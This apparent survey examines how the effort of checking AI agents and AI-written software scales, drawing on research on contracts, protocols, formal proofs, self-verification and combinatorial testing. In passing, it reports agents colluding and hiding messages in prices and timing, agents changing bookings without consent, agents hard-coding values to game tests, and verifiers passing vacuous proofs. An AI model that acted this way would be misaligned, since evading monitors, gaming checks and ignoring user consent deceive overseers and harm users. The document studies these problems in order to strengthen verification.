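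These totals combine tasks that take different amounts of effort, since inspecting a model's goals is far more work than logging an agent's state. The observations must also be repeated for as long as the system runs. The comparison with pairs assumes that direct checking covers every pair of agents. Direct checking also grows linearly if each agent deals with only a few others, but if any group of agents might conspire, the number of groups grows exponentially.

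The argument also depends on violations being observable. Pierucci and colleagues themselves cite research on agents that hide messages in prices, timing and product descriptions. Suppose breaking a rule earns an agent $1,000. If the monitor catches half of all violations, the fine must exceed $2,000 to deter the agent. If it catches one in a hundred, the fine must exceed $100,000, and if it catches none, no fine is large enough.

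Collusion is even harder to handle. The graph is supposed to make compliance each agent's best response, but a group may profit from breaking a rule together even when no member would gain alone. If the group's profit grows with its size, sanctions that deter ten agents may not deter a hundred, so the team must recheck the graph as the population grows. Detecting collusion can also mean comparing every pair of agents' prices, which takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 agents. A single measure of market concentration needs only one figure per agent, but it could miss a small cartel.

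The rules may have to grow too. Pierucci and colleagues say that no single graph suits every setting and that finding a good one means searching a very large number of possibilities. The work of checking a graph rises with the square of its number of states, so it stays in proportion to the population only if the number of states grows no faster than the square root of *N*. If every new agent needed its own state, the work would again grow with the square of *N*.

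A companion paper, also titled *Institutional AI* (2026), tested the approach on language-model agents that compete in simulated markets. The agents colluded less under enforced rules than with no rules or with a prompt that merely forbade collusion. This supports the claim that enforcement can work, but the experiment measured how the agents divided the markets, not how checking effort grows. Sanctions also do nothing about honest mistakes, such as the failed sale in the online shop, where no agent broke a rule or gained from the failure.

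### Writing contracts and stopping leaks

Somebody has to write the contracts and keep them accurate as the software changes. The number of contracts grows with the number of components, so this work can stay in proportion to the software, but it may add a lot to the effort per component. Good records help with maintenance. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which describes module-by-module proofs for AI agents, gives the example of a payment provider that changes its access policy, where the team can trace which contracts have proofs that depend on the old policy.

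Language models could write the contracts, but a well-formed contract can still have the wrong meaning. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which 96.1% of translations from plain language into a formal planning language were grammatically valid, but at most 34.2% kept the intended meaning. They expect further studies to change the second figure substantially, and newer models may well do better. If people still have to read every contract, the hours they spend will grow with the number of contracts.

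Components can also affect each other in ways that no contract mentions, for example through timing or shared data. A contract can include a time limit, as the stock agent's does. For shared data, Parnas proposed putting each data structure in one module with the procedures that change it. A hundred agents that use one database then have 100 interactions with the module that owns it, instead of 4,950 potential clashes with each other. This works only if that module can serve each agent properly whatever the others do. If one agent's heavy use slows the database for everyone, the agents are affecting each other again. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* relies on isolation between modules and leaves shared resources to more general methods.

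Agents that run on the same model tend to fail on the same tasks, which is another hidden connection between them. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested pairs of agents on 18,000 tasks in which one agent hands work to the other. Two copies of one model failed together on 90.0% of the tasks on which either failed. Suppose a writing agent and a reviewing agent each fail on 10% of tasks. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1% of tasks, but with that much overlap both would fail on about 9.5%. Using a different model for the second agent weakened the connection significantly.

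This makes it harder to calculate a system's reliability from tests of its parts. If a team knows nothing about how failures overlap, it can't guarantee any reliability above zero for a chain of *m* agents whose average reliability is below 1 − 1/*m*, which is 75% for four agents and 99% for a hundred. Bhardwaj and colleagues get better guarantees by measuring how agents fail together, but their calculation covers all 2^*m* combinations of success and failure, which is 16 for four agents and more than a million for twenty.

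### Protocols for agents that use ordinary language

Contracts are hardest to apply where agents communicate in ordinary language, because the same request can be read in many ways. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) compares nine protocols and finds no universally accepted standard. *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) proposes contracts that list what each agent must receive and produce, such as a review log from a reviewing agent. A program can easily check that the log exists, but the log's existence doesn't show that the review was good.

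*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) checks what agents do by applying contracts to the record of their tool calls. In its example, the contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation and guarantees that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. The monitor distinguishes failed assumptions from broken guarantees, so a team can see whether to repair the agent or the systems around it.

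Session types, an idea from programming-language research, specify the order of messages in a conversation. In the version for several participants, a designer writes one global protocol, and a tool derives each participant's part from it. Checking the protocol once and each agent against its own part could keep the work proportional to the number of agents. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes ZipperGen, a system that uses message diagrams in a similar way. ZipperGen derives local programs that cannot deadlock, so agents would not end up waiting on one another in a circle. Choreographies are programs that describe all the participants' messages together. kirancodes finds them too weak for practical distributed protocols but well suited to the one-off interactions between AI agents.

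A type checker can't guarantee in advance that a language model will follow a protocol, so Sikaroudi's library, Concordat, enforces it while the agent runs. On each turn, Concordat offers the model only the tools that the protocol currently allows. It also checks each protocol for dead ends when a developer defines it, and rejects specialised versions of an agent that could bypass the original's rules.

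Sikaroudi tested it on 50 simulated airline tasks, where the policy requires an explicit "yes" from the customer before any change to a booking. The simulated customers first refused to confirm and told the agent to get on with it. An ordinary agent running gpt-4.1 made unconfirmed changes in 13 of the 50 tasks, and one running Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 29 of 128 runs. The Concordat agent made none, with no significant difference in task success. In one set of runs, the benchmark gave full marks to 8 of the 13 tasks with a violation, because the booking ended up as expected.

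The zero was guaranteed, because Concordat and the scoring used the same test for consent. That test is a crude keyword match that would accept "yes, but not that one", so Sikaroudi recommends that real systems use a structured confirmation, such as a button. The experiment also covered only one agent at a time, and Sikaroudi leaves protocols for several agents to future work.

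## How much of the checking people must do themselves

Good structure limits how much checking is needed, but it doesn't determine how much of that checking people must do and how much machines can do.

### The novelty bottleneck

The most explicit argument that human effort will stay proportional to the size of the task comes from Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*. Liang treats a task as a series of *E* decisions, such as which database to use or what to do when a payment fails. A fraction ν (the Greek letter nu) of these decisions are novel, meaning the agent can't reliably guess what the person wants. Human effort *H* has four parts:

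*H* = specification + verification + correction + decomposition

Specification means telling the agent what it can't guess. If each novel decision takes one unit of effort to explain, specification takes ν*E* units. Verification means checking the output, and the output grows with the number of decisions. Liang assumes that any meaningful check covers at least a fixed share of the output, so verification takes at least *vE* units for some constant *v*.

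Correction needs a short derivation. Liang assumes that the agent makes a small random error of typical size σ at each step, and that these errors add up like a random walk. After *t* steps, the agent has typically drifted about σ√*t* from what the person intended. Someone who can tolerate a drift of δ has to step in about every δ²/σ² steps, or *E*σ²/δ² times over the whole task, which is again proportional to *E*. Decomposition means splitting the task into pieces an agent can manage, and Liang simply assigns it a constant effort per decision. If *c* and *d* are the constants for correction and decomposition, the total is

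*H* = (ν + *v* + *c* + *d*) × *E*

In Liang's model, a better agent can lower any of the four constants, but the exponent stays at 1 unless all of them reach zero. If they do, the exponent drops to 0 and human effort no longer depends on the size of the task.

Two of Liang's simulated agents illustrate this. For both, 30% of decisions are novel, explaining one takes a unit of effort, and correcting an error takes two. The weaker agent gets 95% of routine decisions and 30% of novel ones right. The stronger agent gets 99% and 70% right, catches 80% of its own errors, and produces output that takes less effort to inspect. The simulation leaves out decomposition.

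| Human effort, in units | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining 300 novel decisions | 300 | 300 |
| Inspecting the output | 50 | 20 |
| Correcting errors | 490 | 39 |
| Total for 1,000 decisions | 840 | 359 |
| Total for 10,000 decisions | 8,400 | 3,588 |

The stronger agent cuts human effort by more than half, but a task ten times larger still takes ten times the effort. Most of the remaining effort goes into explaining things to the agent, because Liang keeps the share of novel decisions at 30% for both agents. An agent with more information about its user would need fewer explanations.

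Liang also considers teams in which several people each direct agents. Adding people divides the work, but they have to agree with one another and integrate what their agents produce. At the best team size, elapsed time grows with the square root of the task's size, so a task four times larger takes twice as long. Total human effort still grows in proportion to the task. In Liang's example of 5,000 decisions, agents that cut the human work per decision tenfold reduce the best team size from 100 people to 18. Elapsed time falls by less than half, because faster agents produce more output to integrate.

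### Assumptions behind the straight line

Liang's simulations produced exponents between 0.999 and 1.004. Every simulated decision takes the same average effort, so total effort had to grow linearly with the number of decisions. The arithmetic in the table gives the same effort per decision as the simulation. Liang calls the linear result "essentially bookkeeping" and says the lack of any middle ground is the prediction most likely to be wrong.

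Human effort grows more slowly than the task only if the effort per decision falls as tasks get larger. This could happen if a single instruction settles many decisions, as "Store every time in UTC" might settle hundreds in a large program. Liang expects such instructions mainly to lower the coefficient, but accepts that they could push the exponent somewhat below 1. At an exponent of 0.9, a task ten times larger would take 7.9 times the effort.

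Learning during the task would change the result much more. Suppose the chance that a decision needs explaining falls in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of decisions so far. A person would then explain about 7.5 decisions in a task of 1,000 and only 9.8 in a task of 10,000. Liang thinks this is the most likely way for the model to fail, but in March 2026 knew of no system that learned this way.

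The model also assumes that each decision is either novel or routine. Allowing for partial guesses wouldn't change the exponent, because if each decision has a fixed chance of needing a person, the number that need one still grows in proportion to the total. The model further assumes that people know what they want from the start. If they find out only by reacting to what the agent builds, they have to be involved more. Liang leaves out agents that pursue goals of their own, which would need no instructions.

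The remaining assumption is that people must inspect the output. Liang accepts that tests or proofs could keep human verification effort from growing with the size of the task, and that for some goals the effort of specification doesn't grow either. Someone could ask an agent to turn $10,000 into an app that earns $100,000 a year, then check the result on a bank statement. But the agent might propose an app that is legally doubtful or likely to fail after six months. Each objection the person raises adds an instruction, and Liang expects people to raise more objections on larger projects.

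Even if the exponent is exactly 1, the coefficient can fall substantially. Liang supposes that a person checks an agent often enough to keep the chance of success between checks at 80% or more. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the person can check every 22 steps, or about 455 times in a task of 10,000 steps. At 99.9%, the person can check every 223 steps, or about 45 times. A team whose projects grow tenfold while its agents improve that much would do no more checking than before. Liang cites productivity studies as consistent with the model, but they don't estimate an exponent for human hours, so they don't test the model's central claim.

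### Cheap automation and scarce experts

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, also expect people to limit how much work agents can usefully do, but their argument is about prices. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result follows a different formula:

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience

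The feedback delay is how long a mistake takes to show, from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a venture investment. Experienced people can often foresee an outcome without waiting for it, but they charge more. If wages rise as experience to the power 1.5, someone with four times the experience earns eight times as much per hour. They need a quarter of the time, so each check costs twice as much.

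A firm automates a task when an agent costs less than a worker. It pays for checking only when the cost fits its verification budget, which depends largely on who bears the loss if something goes wrong. When the agent is cheaper than a worker but checking exceeds that budget, the firm has a reason to deploy the agent's work unchecked, because it keeps the savings while other people bear much of the harm. Recorded checking effort can then stay flat as the amount of unverified software grows, as with the online shop that grew to 30 agents and still had two testers.

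Catalini and colleagues think the supply of qualified checkers may also shrink. People become experts partly by doing routine work, which agents are taking over, and the judgments of existing experts become data for training their replacements.

This model is theoretical and includes no measurements of checking effort. It measures cost in money, not hours. If an expert spends one hour approving a five-year plan, the formula includes the cost of being responsible for it for all five years. The model also counts any check that becomes measurable, such as running a unit test, as execution instead of verification. Human verification is therefore whatever machines can't yet measure, and Catalini and colleagues don't estimate how much that is. Much of software is at the favourable end of their scale because feedback is quick. For example, a customer of the online shop would notice a missing parcel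 within days.

### Leaving people the specification

Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof assistant Lean, believes machines can do most of the checking. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), he proposes to "let AI move fast, but make it prove its work". In a proof assistant, someone states a property of code as a theorem and supplies a proof, and a small part of the assistant, called the kernel, checks every step. The kernel needs only a few thousand lines of code, so people can audit all of it, and they don't have to trust the AI that wrote the code and the proof.

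The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that when models write proofs, "it doesn’t matter if they hallucinate nonsense", because a proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the agent has to try again. Kleppmann expects people to stop reading AI-written code, just as they no longer read the machine code that compilers produce. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls this way of working "vericoding", in which a person writes a formal specification, an AI writes the program and the proof, and a small checker confirms the result.

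None of them expects human work to vanish. Kleppmann thinks the difficulty "will move to correctly defining the specification", which still takes expertise but far less labour than writing proofs by hand. De Moura calls specification "the core engineering discipline" and suggests a shortcut in which a person writes a slow program that is obviously correct, and an AI writes a fast one and proves that the two always give the same results.

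De Moura also argues that if each component has a proof against a shared specification, the combination is correct by construction. He therefore expects the advantage of proof over testing to grow faster than the system. As with the contracts in the online shop, the argument depends on the specification covering every way the components can affect each other.

De Moura's main example is zlib, a widely used compression library written in C. An AI agent rewrote it in Lean with little human guidance, and the new version passed the library's existing tests. The agent then proved that compressing and decompressing any data smaller than one gibibyte returns the original. He considers the size limit an accident of how the agent built the proof. The theorem is a strong guarantee against losing data, but a compressor and decompressor that both left their input unchanged would also satisfy it. People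 still had to rely on the tests, or on further theorems, to know that the program compresses files in the zlib format.

### AI-written proofs at the scale of real systems

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system that universities use for teaching. It has 6,657 lines of code and was not designed for verification. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, or 240 lines for every line of xv6. Agents wrote nearly 1.3 million lines of the proof, and software tools generated the rest. The project took 102 days, including building a new framework for reasoning about the hardware.

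Under one of the resulting theorems, a user who types a command to print "hello world" can see only those words or one of a listed set of errors. This has to hold whatever order several processor cores act in, and after a power failure at any moment.

The proof assistant checked the proofs, so the two researchers didn't inspect them. Changing and recompiling the source code could alter instructions and addresses throughout the program, but when the researchers did this, an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours. The agents also kept shared notes and built tools that made later repairs quicker. The models themselves didn't change, but this is a kind of learning within a project, and it suggests that Liang's assumption of no learning is too strict.

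The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, including one caused by an interaction between two parts of the system. User programs and the kernel's own messages both wrote to the same output device, and each checked that the device had room before writing. The proofs of the two routes succeeded separately, but the proof failed when the agents tried to combine them, because both checks could pass at the same moment and the two writes could together overflow the device. The failed proof exposed the conflict without a person having to guess that it might exist.

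The human effort was still considerable. Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the framework in detail and were heavily involved in designing the intermediate specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper. They also had to trust an existing formal model of the processor, which contained a bug that was discovered when part of the proof failed.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how a single engineer, working evenings and weekends, directed a fleet of AI agents to design a network chip in weeks, while a proof kernel checked every mathematical claim. It concludes that AI has made proofs easier to produce but has not, by itself, made them easier to trust. The project depended on the kernel to establish that the proofs could be trusted.

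Benchmarks show rapid progress on a narrower task. DafnyBench gives a model programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, without the hints the verifier needs. The model has to restore the hints without changing the specification. The original study reported a best success rate of about 68%. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that when the 2025 Vericoding Benchmark study repeated the test, the best single model reached about 89%, and about 96% of the programs were solved by at least one model.

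Whole repositories were harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 projects with several modules each and asked them to write the code and prove that it met 2,705 specifications. In August 2026, the best agent completed 27 projects, and ten had not been completed by any agent. Agents failed mostly on properties that span several modules, consistency between the parts of a protocol, and specialised mathematics. They tended to work on each specification separately when they needed a library of shared intermediate results. These failures suggest that interactions make proofs harder for machines as well, but scores rose so fast on DafnyBench that the best agent may soon complete more than 27 projects.

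### When a model checks its own work

Most software has no formal specification, and companies increasingly use AI reviewers instead. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model can check its own reports, spreadsheets and code changes without an answer key or a stronger model to consult.

The VeriHarness system starts with ten attempts at the same task. One copy of the model looks for evidence to settle where the attempts disagree, and another looks for errors in what they all agree on. The model then chooses the best attempt and corrects it. In the paper's example, two attempts take a company's revenue from a draft report and a third takes it from the final version, but all three give the figure in dollars. The first check establishes that the final report is the right source. The second finds that the currency should be euros, an error that comparing the attempts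 could not have revealed.

Across five benchmarks, the average score rose by 6.2 points to 53.4 with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and by 6.4 points to 56.1 with Claude Opus 4.8. Selecting an attempt cost $1.44 per task with the first model and $3.92 with the second, and revising it cost about three times as much. The attempts cost far more, at almost $40 for each set of ten. The team spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 of them.

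People wrote a library of 18 checking guides but did not check individual tasks themselves. In a later experiment, the model wrote its own guides from graded failures and did better with those on new tasks. This is an encouraging sign that human effort may not have to grow with the amount of work. But average scores were still in the fifties, far too low for people to stop reviewing the output, although newer models than the two tested are already in use.

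Agreement between attempts was a poor sign of correctness. On a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal tasks, ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 all gave the same answer on 917 points, and 34% of those answers were wrong. Choosing between attempts raised the score by 0.6 points on tasks where all ten agreed and by 6.1 points where they disagreed. The search for shared errors never rejected a unanimous answer that was right, but it missed many that were wrong. In about 70% of those misses, the verifier had confirmed a correct intermediate result, but the mistake was in a later step. Zhang and colleagues observe that the verifier tended to stop checking where the original attempts had stopped.

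Repeated checking works well only if the checks are independent. Suppose one check misses 20% of errors. Three independent checks together miss 0.8%, or 8 errors in 1,000. Now suppose that half of the errors one check misses, or 10% of all errors, are ones that every copy of the model misses. Three checks then miss about 101 errors in 1,000, and more checks cannot bring that below 100.

If a model's blind spots hide a fixed share of its errors, the number of hidden errors grows in proportion to the software. More checking by the same model won't find them, and because nobody knows where they are, people may have to search the whole output, or at least a sample of it. Cheap AI reviews may persuade people that they don't need to. Catalini and colleagues similarly warn that AI checkers can make it seem affordable to verify more work while actual reliability falls.

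The remedy is a check that doesn't fail in the same places. VeriHarness partly does this by using source files and recalculation. A different model can also help, as Bhardwaj and colleagues found in tests of paired agents. A proof kernel goes further, because it isn't a language model and doesn't have to interpret a request.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

However, a kernel only checks code against a specification. If one model misreads a request and writes both the specification and the code, the proof can succeed even though the program is wrong, because both contain the same mistake.

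Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, tested how much a successful verification proves. They rebuilt an existing system that writes programs in Dafny and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on a standard set of 164 short problems, ten times each. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those contained no statement of what the result should be. Dafny had proved little more about these programs than that they were well formed and would finish. Only 1.9% had a proof tied to a separate specification.

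The 1.9% figure slightly overstates the problem, because a few programs stated the desired result within the code, which can be just as good. The system's instructions also included an example that didn't state the desired result, so the model was following its prompt. Vempaty and colleagues criticise the habit of reporting the 99.1% as if it measured correctness.

They also tested their own system, which ties every proof to a specification. Claude Opus 4.7 writes the specification, the code and the proof. On two sets of problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. The tests could be at fault in some cases, but a weak specification is an obvious possible cause. For example, if a program should return the largest number in a list but the model specifies only that the result is at least zero, a program that always returns zero can be proved to meet the specification.

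Tests have a similar weakness, since an agent can pass them without doing the job. De Moura describes a 100,000-line C compiler that AI agents built in two weeks, and says they hard-coded values to satisfy the tests. He argues that nobody can game a proof this way, because it covers every input. That holds only if the agent can't tamper with what it has to prove. Ye and colleagues let agents edit only marked parts of each project and rejected proofs that relied on new axioms, which are statements the kernel accepts without proof.

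A bug in the verifier could also let a false result through. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) therefore treats the large programs that search for proofs as untrusted. Each must supply a certificate with its answer, and a smaller program checks the certificate. AI agents wrote these checkers and proved them correct without human code review. The paper concludes that specifications are "where human attention now belongs".

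Models still make mistakes when they write specifications. Dantas and colleagues cite a planning-language benchmark in which 24.8% to 34.2% of translations were correct in meaning. Their literature search ended in May 2026, so these figures come from models available by then. Kaashoek and Zeldovich report that their most capable agents did well at keeping specifications meaningful, but give no success rate.

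Machines can catch some of these mistakes too. In the Vero benchmark, agents could submit a proof that no program could satisfy a specification, or that the reference program was wrong. This exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. Such proofs can't expose a specification that is consistent but too weak. For example, "Never charge for an item that cannot be shipped" would allow a shop that never charges anybody, and only someone who knows what the shop is for can tell that the specification is inadequate.

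### How much specification people have to read

If machines check the code, how fast human effort grows depends on how much specification people have to read and approve. In the xv6 project, the specifications of individual functions fill 85,030 lines, about 13 for each line of code. If people had to approve all of these, they would be better off reading the program.

People don't have to check the internal specifications themselves. The proof assistant confirms that the functions together satisfy the main theorem, so a mistake in an internal specification either makes the proof fail or doesn't affect what the theorem guarantees. Anyone relying on the result must still understand that theorem and trust the proof assistant and the model of the hardware. This is the strongest reason to think that human checking could grow more slowly than software. For example, an online shop could go from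 3 agents to 30 and still have a single rule about charging for missing items.

New features usually add to what people must specify, though. The xv6 theorem describes the behaviour of several commands, and each further command would need its own description. If a system ten times larger does ten times as many things for its users, people may have ten times as much to specify, so their work would still grow along a straight line, like Liang's, but with a lower coefficient. If most of the added code helps meet the existing specification, they may have little more to read. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified one system of one size, so their project can't show which case is more typical.

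## How many components a typical fault involves

Whether the effort of checking must grow faster than the system depends heavily on how many conditions must occur together for a fault to appear. If two or three are usually enough, testers can try every combination of that size and skip the larger ones, even in a system with hundreds of parts. If faults commonly need ten or twenty, no practical number of tests will find most of them.

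### Conditions needed to trigger a failure

Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began counting these conditions in 1999. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA system that collects and stores scientific data. For each report, it counted the conditions needed to cause the failure. A microwave oven that fails only when its power is on "High" and its timer is at 20 minutes would have a count of two.

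A table in NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing* lists their results alongside those of five other studies. It shows the percentage of failures that needed no more than a given number of conditions to occur.

| Software | 1 condition | 2 conditions | 3 conditions | 4 conditions | 5 conditions | 6 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
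| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

Researchers planted the errors in the collision-avoidance software, while the errors in the other rows arose naturally. No failure in the table needed more than six conditions. The same is true of the later data sets that SBA Research (2019), an Austrian research centre, added to the comparison, including those for the MySQL database and the NeoKylin operating system. NIST's *Our Research Program* gives six as the maximum for all or nearly all failures in thousands of reports.

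One possible explanation is that branching conditions in programs seldom involve many variables, and a fault inside a branch shows only when the branch's condition holds. Among 7,685 branching conditions in aircraft software, 74% involved one variable and 98% at most three, although one involved 19. Most of the systems in the table had more complicated faults than these figures would predict, perhaps because testing and use remove the simple ones first. That doesn't fit the medical devices, which had some of the simplest faults even though they were already on the market.

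The counting involved a good deal of judgment. The browser and server figures come from *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing* (Kuhn and Reilly, 2002), which used 194 bug reports for Mozilla and 171 for Apache. Many server reports listed a whole set of configuration settings when perhaps one or two mattered, so some counts are too high. Others are too low because a report might name one function that itself sets several conditions.

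Missing information is a bigger problem. Only 109 of the 342 medical-device recalls had enough detail to count the conditions needed to cause the failure, and 106 of those needed at most two. If all the other recalls had needed more than two, the share needing at most two would be 31%, not 97%. That assumption is extreme, but 97% is probably too high, because a failure that depends on many conditions is also hard to diagnose and describe.

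A failure triggered by one condition can involve many components. Kuhn and colleagues mention the warship USS Yorktown, where a zero in one database field caused a division by zero that crashed the local network and disabled the ship. Low condition counts therefore show that testers can provoke most failures with few settings, but not that those failures involve few components.

The most important question for scaling is whether the maximum number of conditions rises as systems grow. The software in the table ranged from about 1,000 to 200,000 lines. Faults in the browser and server involved up to six conditions, while those in the medical devices, most of which were smaller, involved at most four. But the maximum was also four in the NASA system, which was about as large as the server. This is too little evidence to establish a trend in either direction, and many systems today are far larger.

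### Covering arrays

A covering array is a set of tests that includes every combination of values for any two factors, or any three, or whatever number the tester chooses. A factor is anything the tester can vary, such as the browser, the size of an order or the speed of a bank's reply. Ten factors with two values each have 1,024 possible settings, but six tests are enough to cover every pair:

| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
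|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first test sets every factor to 0. Each factor is then 1 in exactly three of the other five tests. There are ten ways to choose those three tests, so each factor can have a different set. Any two factors are both 0 in the first test. They are both 1 in at least one other test, because two sets of three can't fit into five tests without overlapping. Because the two sets differ, each factor is also 1 in some test where the other is 0.

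The same construction with ten tests has room for 126 factors, because there are 126 ways to choose five tests out of nine. Ten tests therefore cover every pair among 100 factors, which have about 10^30 possible settings. For 1,000 factors, 14 tests are enough. In general, the number of tests needed is roughly proportional to

*v*^*t* × log *n*

where *n* is the number of factors, *v* the number of values each can take and *t* the number of factors that a test set must cover together. For a fixed *t*, the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of *n*, which is far slower than the system itself.

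Raising *t* adds many more tests, because each increase of one multiplies the number of tests by about *v*. With ten factors of two values each, 13 tests cover every combination of values for any three factors. With 20 factors of ten values each, 180 tests can cover all pairs, but Kuhn and colleagues estimate that covering every combination for any four factors could take 20,000, still far fewer than the 10^20 possible settings. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that in several studies, test sets with *t* from four to six found every fault that exhaustive testing found.

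The sale in the online shop failed because the bank was slow, only one item was left and a second buyer wanted it. A test set that covers every pair might miss this combination, because its six tests can contain at most 720 of the 960 three-way combinations of ten two-valued factors. The 13-test set would include it if the tester chose suitable values. If the tester chose one minute and one hour for the bank's delay, no test would reveal the fault, because the reservation still stands after one minute and the payment agent gives up after half an hour.

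The logarithmic growth also applies only to the number of tests. If each test runs the whole system and takes time in proportion to the system's size, machine effort grows as *n* log *n*, slightly faster than the system. Someone must list the factors and choose their values, and that work grows at least in proportion to the number of factors.

### Failures on three computers or fewer

Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, came closer to counting components. They randomly sampled 198 serious failures that users had reported in five systems that store or process data across many computers: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. Although these systems typically run on large clusters, 84% of the failures could occur on two computers and 98% on three. All but one needed fewer than ten computers, and the exception needed more than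 1,000 because it occurred only when the number of connections exceeded an operating system limit.

In one HDFS failure, a user uploads a block of data while only one storage server is running. The coordinating server queues the block for copying and records its version as 100. The user then adds to the block, which raises its version to 101, but the queue still lists 100. When a second storage server starts, the coordinating server sends the first one a request to copy version 100. The first server rejects the request because it holds version 101, so the block never gets a second copy.

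Each of these three events is routine, and the failure occurs only when all three happen in that order. Three or fewer events were enough to cause 90% of all the failures, but order mattered in 88% of those that needed more than one event. An ordinary covering array covers combinations of settings, not the order of events, and Kuhn and colleagues warn that their method may work less well where order matters. NIST offers a separate tool that generates tests for sequences.

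Yuan and colleagues also found that a unit test could reproduce 77% of the failures. They use "unit test" broadly. One of theirs starts a small cluster of three processes and controls the order in which they act, which would count as integration testing under ISTQB's syllabus. The finding shows that small, automatic tests can reproduce most of the failures, but not that testing each component alone is enough.

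Yuan and colleagues knew from the reports which events to try, which made reproducing a failure on three computers much easier than discovering it there would have been. Larger clusters still reveal more failures, because they run more varied work and suffer more faults. The sample also contains only failures that developers had confirmed and resolved, so it omits any that nobody could explain.

Some of the worst failures still had simple causes. Of the 48 that affected all or most users, 92% happened because the software mishandled an error it had already detected. In one case, the error handler contained only a log message and the comment "TODO", and a rare restart brought down a cluster of 4,000 computers. Yuan and colleagues judge that simple tests of error-handling code could have prevented 58% of these failures. Each test would cover one error handler, so the effort should grow roughly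 in proportion to the code.

### Systems that are correct until they meet

Other failures escape tests of this kind because no single system contains a fault. In *Fail through the Cracks*, Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023) studied emergent faults between whole products, each independent and correct by its own specification. These faults accounted for 11 of 55 incidents that Google, Microsoft and Amazon had described in public reports.

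In one Google incident, a monitor that was no longer registered reported zero usage to the system that allocates computing resources. The allocation system treated this as the expected load of the user identity service and cut that service's resources. The resulting outage spread to YouTube and Gmail.

Public reports give few technical details, so Tang and colleagues also collected 120 cases from seven open-source systems. In one case, the file system HDFS reported the size of a compressed file as −1, and the data-processing system Spark stopped whenever a file size was negative, though neither convention was wrong by itself.

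These cases are strong evidence against testing components only in isolation, but much weaker evidence against testing small combinations, because Tang and colleagues could list each of the 120 failures under a single pair of systems. The problem was that developers rarely tested the pairs. Only 6% of Spark's integration tests involved another of the systems it depends on. A tool the team built to test Spark together with Hive, a system for managing tables of data, exposed 15 new discrepancies. Most of the 120 failures also ended in a crash, which a test can detect without a complicated check of whether the output is correct.

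The number of pairs to test could still become a burden. Failures occurred in 14 of the 21 pairs that the seven systems can form. Tang and colleagues chose systems that bug reports often mentioned together, so this share is probably higher than usual. But if every new system interacted with two-thirds of the existing ones, the number of pairs to test would grow with the square of the number of systems. Each pair may also need new tests for new versions and configurations. Xu and Sun (2024) observe in *Cross-System Interaction Failures* that as developers divide cloud software into smaller services, each service gets simpler while the interactions become more complex and varied.

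### Failures that outlast their trigger

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes a pattern in which a temporary disturbance pushes a system into a bad state that persists after the disturbance ends. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) works through an example with one client and one server. The server handles 10 requests a second and can queue up to 150. The client sends 5 requests a second. If a request goes unanswered for five seconds, the client retries it, up to five times.

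Normally the server has capacity to spare. In a simulation, Isaacs and colleagues raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then returned it to 5. The server had still not recovered when the simulation ended, half an hour later.

The full queue explains why. A request at the back of it waits about 15 seconds, but by then the client has given up and sent the request again. The server is then busy answering requests that nobody is waiting for. If the client uses all its retries, 5 requests a second become 30, which is three times the server's capacity, so the queue stays full. When Isaacs and colleagues limited the queue to 35, the simulated system recovered. A request then waits at most about 3.5 seconds, so the client gets its answer in time.

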